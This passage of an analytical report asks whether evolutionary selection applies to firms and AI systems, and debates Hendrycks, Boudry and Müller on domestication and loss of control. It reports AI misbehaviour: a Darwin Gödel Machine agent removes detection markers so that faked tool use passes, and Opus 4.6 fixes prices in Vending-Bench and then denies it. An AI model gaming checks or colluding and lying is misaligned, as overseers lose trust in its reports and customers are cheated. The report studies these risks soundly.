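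### When conditions change first

The calculations so far hold s constant, but s can change as customers, laws and technologies do. Suppose that a method alternates between a 3 percent advantage for 20 generations and an equal disadvantage for the next 20. If it starts at 50 percent, it rises to about 65 percent and falls back to 50 in each cycle, so selection acts the whole time but produces no lasting change. With ten-year generations, each phase lasts 200 years. If conditions reversed every ten years, the share would never rise above 51 percent.

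When the trait that selection favors changes steadily, the population's average lags behind it for as long as the change continues. Suppose customers' preferred loaf gets 20 grams lighter in each generation of bakeries, and selection closes a tenth of the gap between the preferred and the average loaf each generation. The gap eventually settles at 200 grams, with the average loaf getting lighter at the same rate as the preferred one.

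Firms could avoid this by changing their own methods, which would be transmission change, but Hannan and Freeman argued that they often can't do so quickly enough. In 1977 they started from the assumption that organizations resist change, which they called structural inertia. "Structural Inertia and Organizational Change" (1984) explained this inertia as a result of selection. Customers, lenders and employees prefer organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. This requires an organization to reproduce the same structure day after day, which makes the structure hard to change. A bakery that supplies a hospital with 300 identical rolls by six every morning keeps the contract because its routine doesn't vary.

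Hannan and Freeman defined an organization as having high inertia if it reorganizes more slowly than its environment changes. A firm that takes five years to replace its ovens and retrain its staff is flexible if tastes change every thirty years and inert if they change every three. They also argued that reorganizing is dangerous. A bakery that switches from bread to wedding cakes gives up its suppliers, its customers and much of what its staff know how to do, and for a while it faces the risks of a new business.

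Daepp and colleagues recount other researchers' mixed findings on how a firm's age affects its risk of failure. Several studies found that young organizations fail more often, while a study of West German businesses found that starting capital protects firms at first. Jesper Sørensen and Toby Stuart argued in 2000 that firms become more competent as they age, but also more specialized in conditions that may not last. The constant death rate among listed companies does not strongly support any of these patterns. However, opposite effects could cancel out, and companies have usually survived their riskiest years before they sell shares to the public.

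If inertia is high, an industry adapts mainly by replacing its members, and this can be much faster than selection for a slight advantage. Suppose that electric ovens become cheaper to run than gas ones, that existing bakeries never change their ovens, and that every new bakery buys electric. If 7 percent of bakeries close each year and are replaced, half of the bakeries have electric ovens after ten years and 99 percent after about 66. This happens even if gas and electric bakeries close at the same rate. Closures make room for the new ovens, but the ovens spread because founders could compare fuel bills.

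## Whether populations of AI systems meet the conditions

Anyone who has the files of an AI system can copy it exactly in minutes, whereas a bakery takes about ten years to produce a successor that resembles it only roughly. Poor copying and slow turnover are two of the main reasons selection among firms explains so little, so AI systems look like better candidates for selection explanations. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, thinks selection will act strongly on AI systems and that people will suffer as a result.

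### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from Lewontin's conditions and reasons in four steps:

1. AI systems will vary, because companies, armies and individuals will adapt them to different jobs.
2. Later systems will resemble earlier ones, because developers reuse code, data and designs, and because systems can imitate one another.
3. Some systems will spread more widely than others, as popular products do.
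4. Selection among such systems favors selfish ones, so the most influential systems will act against human interests.

He uses "selfish" to mean behavior that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. A gene that made male lions care for all cubs would soon disappear, even though lions don't intend to spread their genes.

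Hendrycks expects competition to have the same effect on AI systems. Suppose one company instructs its system never to break the law, and a rival instructs an otherwise identical system not to get caught. The system with the looser instruction has more options, so Hendrycks expects it to do better and spread. Hendrycks also expects companies to drop human checks that cost money and rarely find a mistake. On this argument, careful developers can't solve the problem alone, because less careful ones will outcompete them. Hendrycks allows that worldwide coordination could stop the process.

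The first three steps are easy to accept because their conditions are so loose. Hendrycks counts systems as passing on their traits if each generation learns from earlier ones or is influenced by them in any way. Surnames meet conditions as loose as these. The fourth step is partly true by definition, because he counts whatever spreads at a rival's expense as selfish. He says, for example, that an AI system that takes over someone's job is often behaving selfishly. The frightening claim is the narrower one that systems that deceive people and seek power will spread faster than systems that don't.

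Whether the system with the looser instruction spreads depends on how often deception and lawbreaking are punished. Suppose its use grows 5 percent a year faster than use of the other system, but each year the authorities catch some of the firms using it and make them stop. If they catch 2 percent, its use still grows about 3 percent a year faster, and it would take about 300 years to go from 1 to 99 percent of firms. If they catch more than about 4.8 percent, its share shrinks.

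Exact copying can make punishment more effective. Suppose that 100 firms use the same version, each with an independent 2 percent chance of exposure in a year, and that the developer withdraws the version everywhere at the first exposure. The version has only a 13 percent chance of lasting the year. If the developer can't or won't withdraw it, each firm faces only its own 2 percent risk.

### The comparison with domestic animals

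The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs, like wolves, meet the conditions, since they vary, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of puppies. But people decide which dogs breed and have often killed dogs that bit them, so many breeds are meek and obedient. Biologists usually call a species domesticated when people control its reproduction, and by that test today's AI systems are domesticated. OpenAI built GPT-5, for example, rather than GPT-4 producing it by competing in the wild and making altered copies of itself.

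Boudry and Friederich think that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He uses Lewontin's definition, which covers breeder selection, to show that AI systems undergo it, but he predicts selfishness from examples of blind selection, such as lions, where no one sets the criteria. Hendrycks defends ignoring this difference by saying that it has little theoretical importance in biology. The difference doesn't affect whether a population evolves at all, but, as Boudry and Friederich reply, it does affect which traits spread. They add that domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

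Competition among breeders need not favor dangerous products either. Airlines have competed hard for decades while flying has become much safer, because passengers, regulators and courts punish airlines for accidents. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures at the airline and contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich make a similar argument about nuclear power, though they concede that AI has far more uses than a reactor and that engineers understand it less well. Accidents are also much easier to notice than deception, since a customer may never learn that a sales assistant misled her.

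Boudry and Friederich are less convincing on deception. Hendrycks suggests that a selfish system might behave well during testing to survive it. They reply that such a system must already be selfish, so Hendrycks assumes what he sets out to prove. But selection on test results can favor misleading behavior without any selfish motive. If two versions are equally accurate but one sounds more confident, testers may keep that one, and later versions will inherit a manner that makes mistakes harder to spot.

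*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, *PNAS*, April 2026) makes almost the same distinction as Boudry and Friederich. In its "breeder" scenarios, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In its "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. One example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulation from around 1990 in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites soon appeared that used other programs' copying instructions instead of carrying their own.

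The two sides disagree mainly about how closely AI development resembles an ecosystem. Boudry answered the article in *PNAS* in July 2026 with *Domesticated, not feral*, which says the article overstates the danger, and the three scientists replied in the same journal. To judge between them, we need to know how well AI systems meet each condition and who does the selecting.

### What AI systems inherit

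As with bakeries and baking methods, the answer depends on what we count.

| Population | What passes on | How closely copies resemble the original | Who decides what to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running copies of one model | The whole model | Exactly | Whoever runs it |
| Altered versions of open models | The model, with changes | Closely in some traits, loosely in others | Anyone who downloads it |
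| A company's successive models | Code, data and training methods | Loosely | The company |
| Agents that rewrite their own code | The agent's code | Exactly, apart from the edits | Whoever sets the test |

A language model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Copies of the weights are identical, so selection cannot act among running copies of one model, however many there are. Differences arise when someone alters a copy, most often by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples.

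Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg traced this process in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). They studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and built family trees linking altered models to their parents. Models in the same family resembled one another more than they resembled outsiders, as inheritance requires, but siblings tended to be more alike than parent and child. For example, if ten people each adapt a multilingual model for English speakers, the ten results will have more in common with one another than with the original.

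This is transmission change in Price's terms, and it had a direction. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg found that models moved from many languages towards English only, and from restrictive licenses towards permissive ones, often in breach of the parent model's license terms. Tens of thousands of people were altering models independently, and many made the same changes. This looks more like cultural attraction than random mutation.

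Traits can also pass between models through training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model to favor owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal about 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterward. A copy trained on numbers from a model that gave harmful answers also gave harmful answers, about 10 percent of the time, even though they had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

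This weakens the breeder's control over inheritance, because someone who removes everything suspicious from the training data may still pass on an unwanted trait. The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different starting models, so it probably works mainly within a family of models. But Boudry and Friederich stress that developers borrow ideas across families, which tangles the lines of descent. The students in the experiment also trained only on one teacher's output, whereas ordinary training data is much more mixed.

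### What AI systems write to one another

AI systems increasingly pass on instructions, summaries and notes as well as weights, and they copy the texts much less faithfully than the weights. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Jérémy Perez and colleagues ran a transmission-chain experiment with language models in place of people. Each model received a text, rewrote or continued it, and passed the result to the next. Over the chain, the texts drifted towards particular levels of positivity, difficulty, length and toxicity. This tendency was stronger when the instructions left more freedom, and stronger for toxicity than for length.

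A company could run a thousand identical copies of a model and still see its procedures change as the copies summarize them for one another. It can prevent this by having every copy read the original text. Taking a majority vote among ten copies would help less, because identical copies tend to share their biases.

### Variation and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Most of the change in an AI model happens during training. The usual method repeatedly adjusts all the model's weights, moving each one slightly in the direction calculated to reduce the model's errors. This changes a single system rather than selecting among members of a population. Selection occurs when developers train several versions and keep one, or when users choose among the available models.

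Some researchers use selection to build AI systems. A well-known recent example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues described in 2025. It began with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. In each round the system picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents, giving better odds to agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent examined records of its failures, proposed an improvement and rewrote its own code to produce a new agent. The system then tested the new agent and added it to the archive if it still worked.

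After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of a set of real software problems, up from 20 percent, and 30.7 percent of a second set of tasks, up from 14 percent. The underlying language model stayed the same, so the gains came from changes to the code around it, such as better tools for editing files. Performance improved far less without the archive, when each new agent was built from the latest one. These results are good evidence of cumulative selection, since some of the best agents descended from ones that had not looked promising at the time.

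This was also breeder selection. Müller and colleagues see such systems as moving towards an ecosystem, but Boudry correctly points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that in this system people chose the tests, and success on them largely determined which agents had offspring. The variation was not blind either, because a language model trained on a large amount of human code proposed each change.

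Breeder selection still produced something that the breeders didn't want. In one run, the researchers wanted agents that would stop pretending to have used a tool when they hadn't. One agent got a high score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect the pretense, which they discovered because they had kept a record of every change. No agent needed a drive to survive for this to happen, because selection favored high scores on a test that relied on the markers.

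### How many rounds of selection there are

Hendrycks expects several generations of AI to pass within minutes, and thinks systems might eventually modify themselves thousands of times an hour. Copying can be that fast, but selection can act only after differences in success appear. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to run 80 rounds on the software problems, or roughly four hours per round, mostly because each new agent had to attempt many tasks. Finding out whether customers stay loyal to a system, or whether it breaks the law without getting caught, takes far longer.

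OpenAI's numbered models went from GPT-1 to GPT-5 between 2018 and 2025, four successions in seven years, and companies release smaller updates every few months. Even with a release every three months, a trait with a 10 percent advantage per release would take about 24 years to spread from 1 to 99 percent of the population. Engineers redesign large parts of a model between releases, so their foresight matters more than sorting on that timescale.

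Shares of use can change much faster, because a customer can often replace one model with another in an afternoon. Suppose that a flattering assistant and a plain one are otherwise equal, that the flattering one attracts 55 users for every 45 the plain one would attract from the same starting share, and that all users choose again each month. The ratio of flattering to plain then grows by 22 percent a month, and the flattering assistant goes from 1 to 99 percent of use in under four years. So selection can quickly change which existing traits are common among AI systems, though it has had few rounds to build new ones.

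### What has to survive

The engineer Eric Drexler doubts that whole AI systems undergo the kind of selection that produces a drive to survive. In an essay that Boudry quotes in *What Does AI Want?*, Drexler writes that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures. A product may also consist of dozens of models that a company starts up for brief tasks, with "no persistent, unified entity".

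The concept of an interactor makes his point more precise. A bakery's routines usually disappear when it closes, but when someone shuts down an AI agent, its weights stay on the server and can be used for the next task. An agent that resisted being switched off would leave no more copies of its weights than one that stopped when told to, and might well leave fewer if the developer noticed.

A model version is a better candidate for the interactor, because a company may stop running a version that loses its customers. Traits that make people attached to a version can then help keep it running. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users complained, some because they missed GPT-4o's warmer manner, and within about a week OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Drexler's argument removes a reason to expect agents that try to preserve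 themselves, but it doesn't rule out selection for models that people find hard to give up.

### Breeding for ability

Müller and colleagues think the comparison with livestock fails because of the traits being selected. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that people have bred animals and plants for traits that don't affect human control over their reproduction. For example, a cow that gives more milk is no harder to fence in. But developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and a more capable system is better able to deceive people or get around their restrictions.

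Boudry's counterexample is chess programs, which developers have selected for playing strength for decades. They now beat every grandmaster but are as easy to control as ever, which shows that ability at a task doesn't bring a desire for power. However, a chess program can only choose moves, whereas a coding agent can run commands, use passwords and send messages. A more capable coding agent can also do more harm when its instructions are careless or its test rewards the wrong thing. Boudry is more convincing about what AI systems want, but Müller and colleagues make the better argument about how hard those systems will be to control.

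Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that breeders of complex AI systems can only judge them "phenotypically", by their behavior and not their inner workings. Tests of behavior easily miss rare failures. A version that fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses has a 37 percent chance of passing 10,000 tests. If it were then used a million times a day, it would fail about a hundred times a day.

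Boudry replies that breeders have nearly always selected by appearance, since they knew nothing of genes. But he and Friederich also mention potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous, which shows that this method can miss dangerous traits. A fault in a widely used AI model also affects more people than a bad temper in one dog, because the model has many identical copies and the fault appears in all of them at once.

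Part of the remaining disagreement is about caution. Müller and colleagues argue that when experts can't rule out the collapse of society, governments should plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry objects that this ignores the benefits people lose, and cites opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. His objection applies more to limits on AI in general than to central human control over the copying of AI systems, the measure Müller and colleagues care about most. Boudry himself supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

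### Many breeders or an ecology

Many people and organizations, rather than a single breeder, decide which AI systems spread. Developers choose which versions to train, release and retire. Businesses and individuals choose among what is on offer, and hobbyists download open models and alter them. Boudry, Müller and colleagues say that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may select for docility, but the platforms that use its models may then select for engagement, and criminals for skill at attack.

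Boudry answers that selection by many people with different tastes still counts as breeding. Medieval farmers improved their crops through countless separate decisions, without anyone planning the result. He also thinks that having varied selectors makes it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish, just as different owners have bred dogs in many directions.

Darwin called the case between breeder selection and blind selection "unconscious selection", a term that Boudry and Friederich mention but do not apply to AI markets. A farmer who keeps his best sheep and eats the rest wants good sheep this year, but over generations he and his neighbors change the breed without meaning to. Users of AI systems are in much the same position, because each chooses by her own criteria but nobody sets the criteria for the population. By this report's definitions, this is breeder selection for traits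 that users see and want, and close to blind selection for traits that come along with them unnoticed.

Flattery is one of those traits. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised users' ideas so lavishly that many people complained, and it withdrew the update within days. OpenAI explained that it had started to train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes, and believed that the changes had together weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. In trials before the release, users had on the whole liked the new version. Many users had rewarded pleasant replies, though none had asked for a model that would praise a bad business plan. The selectors responded to what they could see, as did the bakers who copied free delivery because they could see the vans but not the accounts.

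Boudry would call this domestication working as it should, since the developer noticed and reversed the change. That is fair, but the reversal depended on the developer being able to withdraw the model from everyone at once. Nobody can do that with an open model once people have downloaded it.

Boudry's argument from variety is also weaker for AI than for dogs. Dog breeds diverged because owners kept their animals apart and wanted different things, such as herding, hunting or company. Users of AI systems mostly choose among descendants of a few starting models, and they often consult the same rankings. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg found a drift towards English, which shows that many independent people can push in one direction without a plan, although these people altered models rather than selecting among them.

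Downloads are also very unequal. In a 2024 study of Hugging Face, Cailean Osborne, Jennifer Ding and Hannah Rose Kirk found that more than 70 percent of models had no downloads and 1 percent accounted for 99 percent of downloads. Strong selection could explain this, but random copying also produces a few very popular variants. Many people download a model because others have done so, as typists learned QWERTY because offices used it. To show that selection favors a trait, researchers would have to compare models that differ in that trait but started with similar attention, and total download counts don't provide that comparison.

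For now, the evidence supports Boudry's description, with many breeders who mostly can't see what else they are breeding. A real ecology would need copying to continue without anyone choosing it. All sides of the exchange agree that systems copying themselves without human control would be dangerous, and Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems have already copied themselves.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, another letter to *PNAS*, propose that regulators ask whether the system around a model could become a lineage, in addition to asking how capable the model is. They would check whether the system can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or code carry over, whether it can alter them, whether anything rewards some variants over others, and whether it can reach the outside world through browsers, cloud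 computers or other tools.

The Darwin Gödel Machine would meet most of these criteria, although people set its tests and ran it in isolation. The list therefore identifies systems in which selection can operate, but it doesn't distinguish breeding from an ecology. Rana and Singh's other proposals come closer to doing so, since they would require developers to record each system's ancestry and make every variant revocable. Revocation would work for a model that runs only on its developer's computers. The developer of an open model could record its ancestry but could not recall the files from everyone who already has them.

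## Whether AI-run organizations would meet the conditions better than human firms

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asks why the best corporations don't clone themselves, take over every market and then lose out to even better copies. He answers that evolution needs variation, selection and replication, and that corporations lack replication. They are "made of people", and nobody can copy people as a bacterium copies its DNA. A company can spin off a division, but the new firm may be nothing like its parent.

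This claim is too strong, since franchise chains copy themselves fairly well, and it assumes more market selection than the productivity figures show. But the shortage of copies may also help explain why selection is weak. If the well-managed cotton mills near Mumbai could have copied their busy managers, they might have grown by taking business from their rivals.

### Firms made of copies

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) that AI-run organizations would remove Branwen's obstacle. A company with one excellent AI engineer could run a million copies with the same skills, judgment and tacit knowledge. It could also copy a whole team, such as Fairchild's eight founders, and assign the copies to a thousand projects. Patel imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with AI copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, while a central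 "mega-Sundar" absorbs everything the copies learn.

Patel expects AI-run firms to grow, improve and undergo selection at unprecedented speed. He compares human firms to bacteria, which have stayed simple for three billion years, and AI-run firms to the more complex cells that gave rise to animals and plants. But he is only 25 percent sure that his picture is roughly right, and it assumes AI systems that can do almost anything a person can.

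### Shops run by AI

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, ran an experiment called Project Vend. An agent nicknamed Claudius, built on Anthropic's model Claude, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25 percent discount for Anthropic staff, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but offered them again within days.

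Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, in which loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The researchers let Claudius, the agent running the shop, see what it had paid for each item and made it check prices and delivery times before answering requests. They also gave it an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but Cash granted about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and refunds tripled. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of Cash. People still had to deliver the goods and get the agents out of awkward deals. When the *Wall Street Journal* tried the system in its newsroom, the agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and reporters talked it into giving away its stock.

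Agents have done better in simulations. Andon Labs's Vending-Bench gives a model a simulated vending business to run for a year. According to *Andon Labs lance Pion*, every model failed when the test appeared in late 2024, but Claude Opus 4 beat the human baseline in May 2025. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that, in a later version, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached just under $5,500.

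In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and put an AI agent called Luna in charge of it. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the shop had a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, a budget of $100,000 and two human employees. Five months later a little over $60,000 remained. According to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), the shop had taken in about $20,000, and the AI had cost about as much. Luna was charging $48 for a book that normally sells for $25.

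The true losses are probably larger. Even if all the shop's takings went back into the budget, the budget can have covered only about $60,000 of spending. Five months' rent and the AI bill come to $57,500, which leaves almost nothing for stock and two full-time wages, so Andon Labs is presumably paying some costs separately.

It is also doubtful how much of the shop Luna runs. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist (quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026). Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm, which passed a Swedish labor inspection. The company's co-founder Lukas Petersson told *Fortune* that agents do better in simpler businesses (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, 2026). In September 2026 the company began offering other people Pion, its platform for running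 businesses with agents. Pion is still a research preview with a waiting list, and one company set up nearly all the real businesses described here, so they are far from being a population of independent firms.

### What a copied firm would lack

Copying an AI manager's weights doesn't copy everything the manager has worked out, so two shops run by exact copies of the same AI staff could still operate quite differently. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna, the AI manager, wrote a staff policy and then forgot it. Andon Labs had to remind Luna of the policy before it dealt with an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. A policy like this exists only in notes and messages, so a copy of the firm will have it only if the notes are complete and the new agents consult them.

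Copying an organization also would not copy its customers. A perfect clone of a town's best bakery would open with the right recipe but no regular customers. In the American census data, young plants differed from established ones because demand for their products was weaker, not because they were less efficient.

Patel thinks data and intellectual property would become a firm's main protection once labor is easy to copy. General Motors could hire Tesla's engineers, or run AI systems with equivalent skills, but it couldn't get Tesla's self-driving model or the driving records it was trained on without stealing them. Practices would then pass almost perfectly between branches of one firm but poorly between rivals. This would slow selection among practices, because imitation by rivals lets a practice spread faster than the firms that have it.

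Each copy also needs capital. Patel writes that an extra copy of a star engineer would cost pennies, but running Luna for five months cost as much as the shop took in. A second Andon Market would need another lease and more staff as well as another Luna.

An agent also cannot copy a firm's legal standing. *Principals* (D'Souza, 2026) describes a man who asked Air Canada's website assistant about bereavement fares in 2022 and got the wrong answer. The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what the assistant had told him, but a Canadian tribunal made it pay. The company therefore remains the interactor, since it signs the contracts and can go bankrupt. In San Francisco, Andon Labs signed the lease and legally employs the staff, so copying Luna would not create new firms.

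### Fewer differences and fewer firms

Claudius and its chief executive had many of the same blind spots, which Anthropic attributes to their running on the same underlying model. Anthropic had warned after the first phase that agents based on similar models may go wrong for similar reasons. If one model ran all twenty of a town's bakeries, they would still differ in location, instructions and experience. But a customer who found the words that got free bread from one bakery could use them at the other nineteen. If this put all twenty out of business, there would be no selection because none would survive.

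Models can differ a lot in their Vending-Bench scores, but the owners of real shops can remove that difference in a day by switching models. Petersson said in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* that Andon Labs would change models as new ones came out and try to use the best available. If every owner did the same, the whole industry would improve without any firm gaining on another. Patel's merging would similarly let the copies inside a firm improve together, because whatever one copy learned would soon reach the rest.

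Selection also needs several firms. Patel asks why a company that can create any worker it needs would pay another firm's markup, and whether the first fully automated firm would absorb the whole economy. He draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that firms exist because dealing in the market is costly, so a firm grows as organizing work inside it becomes cheaper. Patel expects much larger firms but not necessarily a single one. Following Branwen, he argues that internal planning can drift from reality unless something outside, such as profit and loss, corrects it.

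That is a good reason to want competitors, but it doesn't guarantee that any will survive. A firm that had absorbed its rivals could plan badly for decades before it failed. Patel suggests that a giant firm might give more money and computing power to the departments that perform best, which would be breeder selection.

Governments can also keep the population of organizations from shrinking. In *Looking back from 2041*, a forum post that imagines a future without predicting it, regulators break up automated conglomerates. Some countries support a variety of management software because they fear mass errors, while others effectively end up with monocultures.

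### Two industries compared

A rough calculation shows how much variation matters. Suppose firms in two industries average 100 on some measure of efficiency. In the first, the same AI model runs every firm, half the firms score 99 and half 101, and copies are exact. In the second, people run the firms, half score 90 and half 110, and a copy keeps only half of its original's distance from 100. In each round, a firm grows 1 percentage point faster for every point it scores above its industry's average, and copies then replace the old firms.

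By Price's equation, the gain from selection is the variance times 0.01. The variance is 1 in the first industry and 100 in the second, so selection adds 0.01 points in the first and 1 point in the second. Loose copying removes half of the second industry's gain, but the remaining 0.5 points are still fifty times the first industry's gain.

The table continues the calculation, assuming that new experiments and mistakes keep restoring the spread in the second industry and that nothing new arises in the first. The last row combines the second industry's variety with the first industry's copying.

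| Points gained through selection | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little variation, exact copies | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Much variation, loose copies | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Much variation, exact copies | 1 | 10 | 100 |

The first industry can never pass 101 because no firm in it scores higher. The second stops at 101 because copying then loses as much in each round as selection adds. Large gains require both accurate copying and a continuing supply of better variants. Patel's firms would need both, so evidence that AI staff can be copied exactly supports only half of his case.

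Faster rounds would speed up selection in the first industry only if customers also reacted faster. Suppose a one-point advantage raises growth by 1 percentage point over ten years. If managers split the decade into 120 monthly rounds, each round brings 1/120 of that growth, and selection still adds only 0.01 points in ten years.

### Redesign, owners and courts

The AI-run shops have improved so far because people changed them. In Project Vend, the gains came from newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, not from closing the worst of many shops and copying the best. In Price's terms, these improvements are transmission change rather than selection, and AI-run firms may allow more transmission change than human firms do.

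Branwen explains that human firms find it hard to learn from failure because bankruptcy gives an owner at most one bit of information about the millions or billions of decisions that led to it. Nobody has a record of who said what to whom. Agents can leave such a record. Andon Labs says that it monitors every interaction and analyzes the traces, so it can look for the decision that caused a loss and correct the instructions that produced it. AI staff are software, so they are easy to copy and to alter. Easy copying could make selection stronger among AI-run firms than among human firms, but selection could still explain a smaller share of their improvement because more of it could come from deliberate changes.

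Redesign can also go against what the market rewards. When several agents competed in Vending-Bench, Opus 4.6 organized price-fixing, steered its competitors towards expensive suppliers and later denied it. Petersson has said that more ruthless models were more profitable in tests. If that held in real markets, selection would favor ruthless models, as Hendrycks fears. But according to *Andon Labs lance Pion*, Anthropic took these findings into account when it trained Opus 4.8, which behaved less deceptively. Owners who wanted the extra profit could still look for another developer's model, so the effect of this restraint depends on how many developers share it.

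Owners also decide whether a firm that loses money stays open. Andon Market is still open because its founders want to learn what AI can do and, as they wrote, do not want to build a chain of AI-run shops. Selection on profit would probably have closed it.

The law limits what an AI manager can do. Andon Labs has had to intervene several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law. Pandey (2026) reports in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that people also reviewed and carried out the dismissal Luna had recommended. For now this is breeder selection, with the owners setting the criteria within legal limits.

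Patel points out a weakness in that control. The AI managers of his imagined firm would know everything about it, while its shareholders would know no more than they do now. Shareholders could judge the firm only by its results, so they might unknowingly reward it for profits made by cheating.

### Competition between institutions that need people and those that don't

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. They think that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people's work and participation. Once AI can replace people, leaders will face pressure to use fewer of them, and leaders who resist will eventually lose their place to those who don't. Companies that insist on strict human oversight, for example, would lose to companies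 that let AI systems make decisions more quickly. Employers must also pay wages and payroll taxes and follow safety rules when they employ people, and few comparable requirements apply to AI.

The argument combines transformational change, in which managers give in to the pressure and replace their staff, with selection, in which firms that resist shrink while others grow. Selection requires some firms to keep resisting long enough to lose. Both processes end with fewer people in charge, so the conclusion could hold even if selection among firms is as weak as the productivity data suggest. Selection matters mainly because employers who refused to replace their staff would lose out to those who did.

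How quickly firms that need few people would displace firms that need many depends on the size of their advantage. If they gain 3 percent a year on their rivals, they take about 150 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of an industry. If they gain 20 percent, they take about 24 years. Both are consistent with a prediction that they will "eventually" win. Andon Market has no such advantage yet, but a single shop with poorly chosen stock is weak evidence of what better models could do in software or finance.

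Kulveit and colleagues must also assume that the environment will keep rewarding firms for needing fewer people. Governments could tax AI labor or require human directors, and customers could prefer shops with human staff. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies will use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Penrose likewise argued that firms change their surroundings. The reply is plausible, but it concerns lobbying and persuasion, which are separate from selection.

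The selection argument is weakest for states. There are only about two hundred, and they rarely disappear, so a country that kept its citizens influential would be unlikely to be replaced soon. Kulveit and colleagues rely more on incentives here. They argue that a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, which could happen even in an isolated country.

They also write that, in the past, systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed because they depended on people, and that such systems could survive if AI did the work. This claim about selection requires only that the pressure against neglecting people weaken, not that institutions without people outcompete institutions that depend on them. But that pressure was never strong or quick. Millions of people died in the Soviet famine of 1932–33, and the Soviet state lasted another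 58 years.
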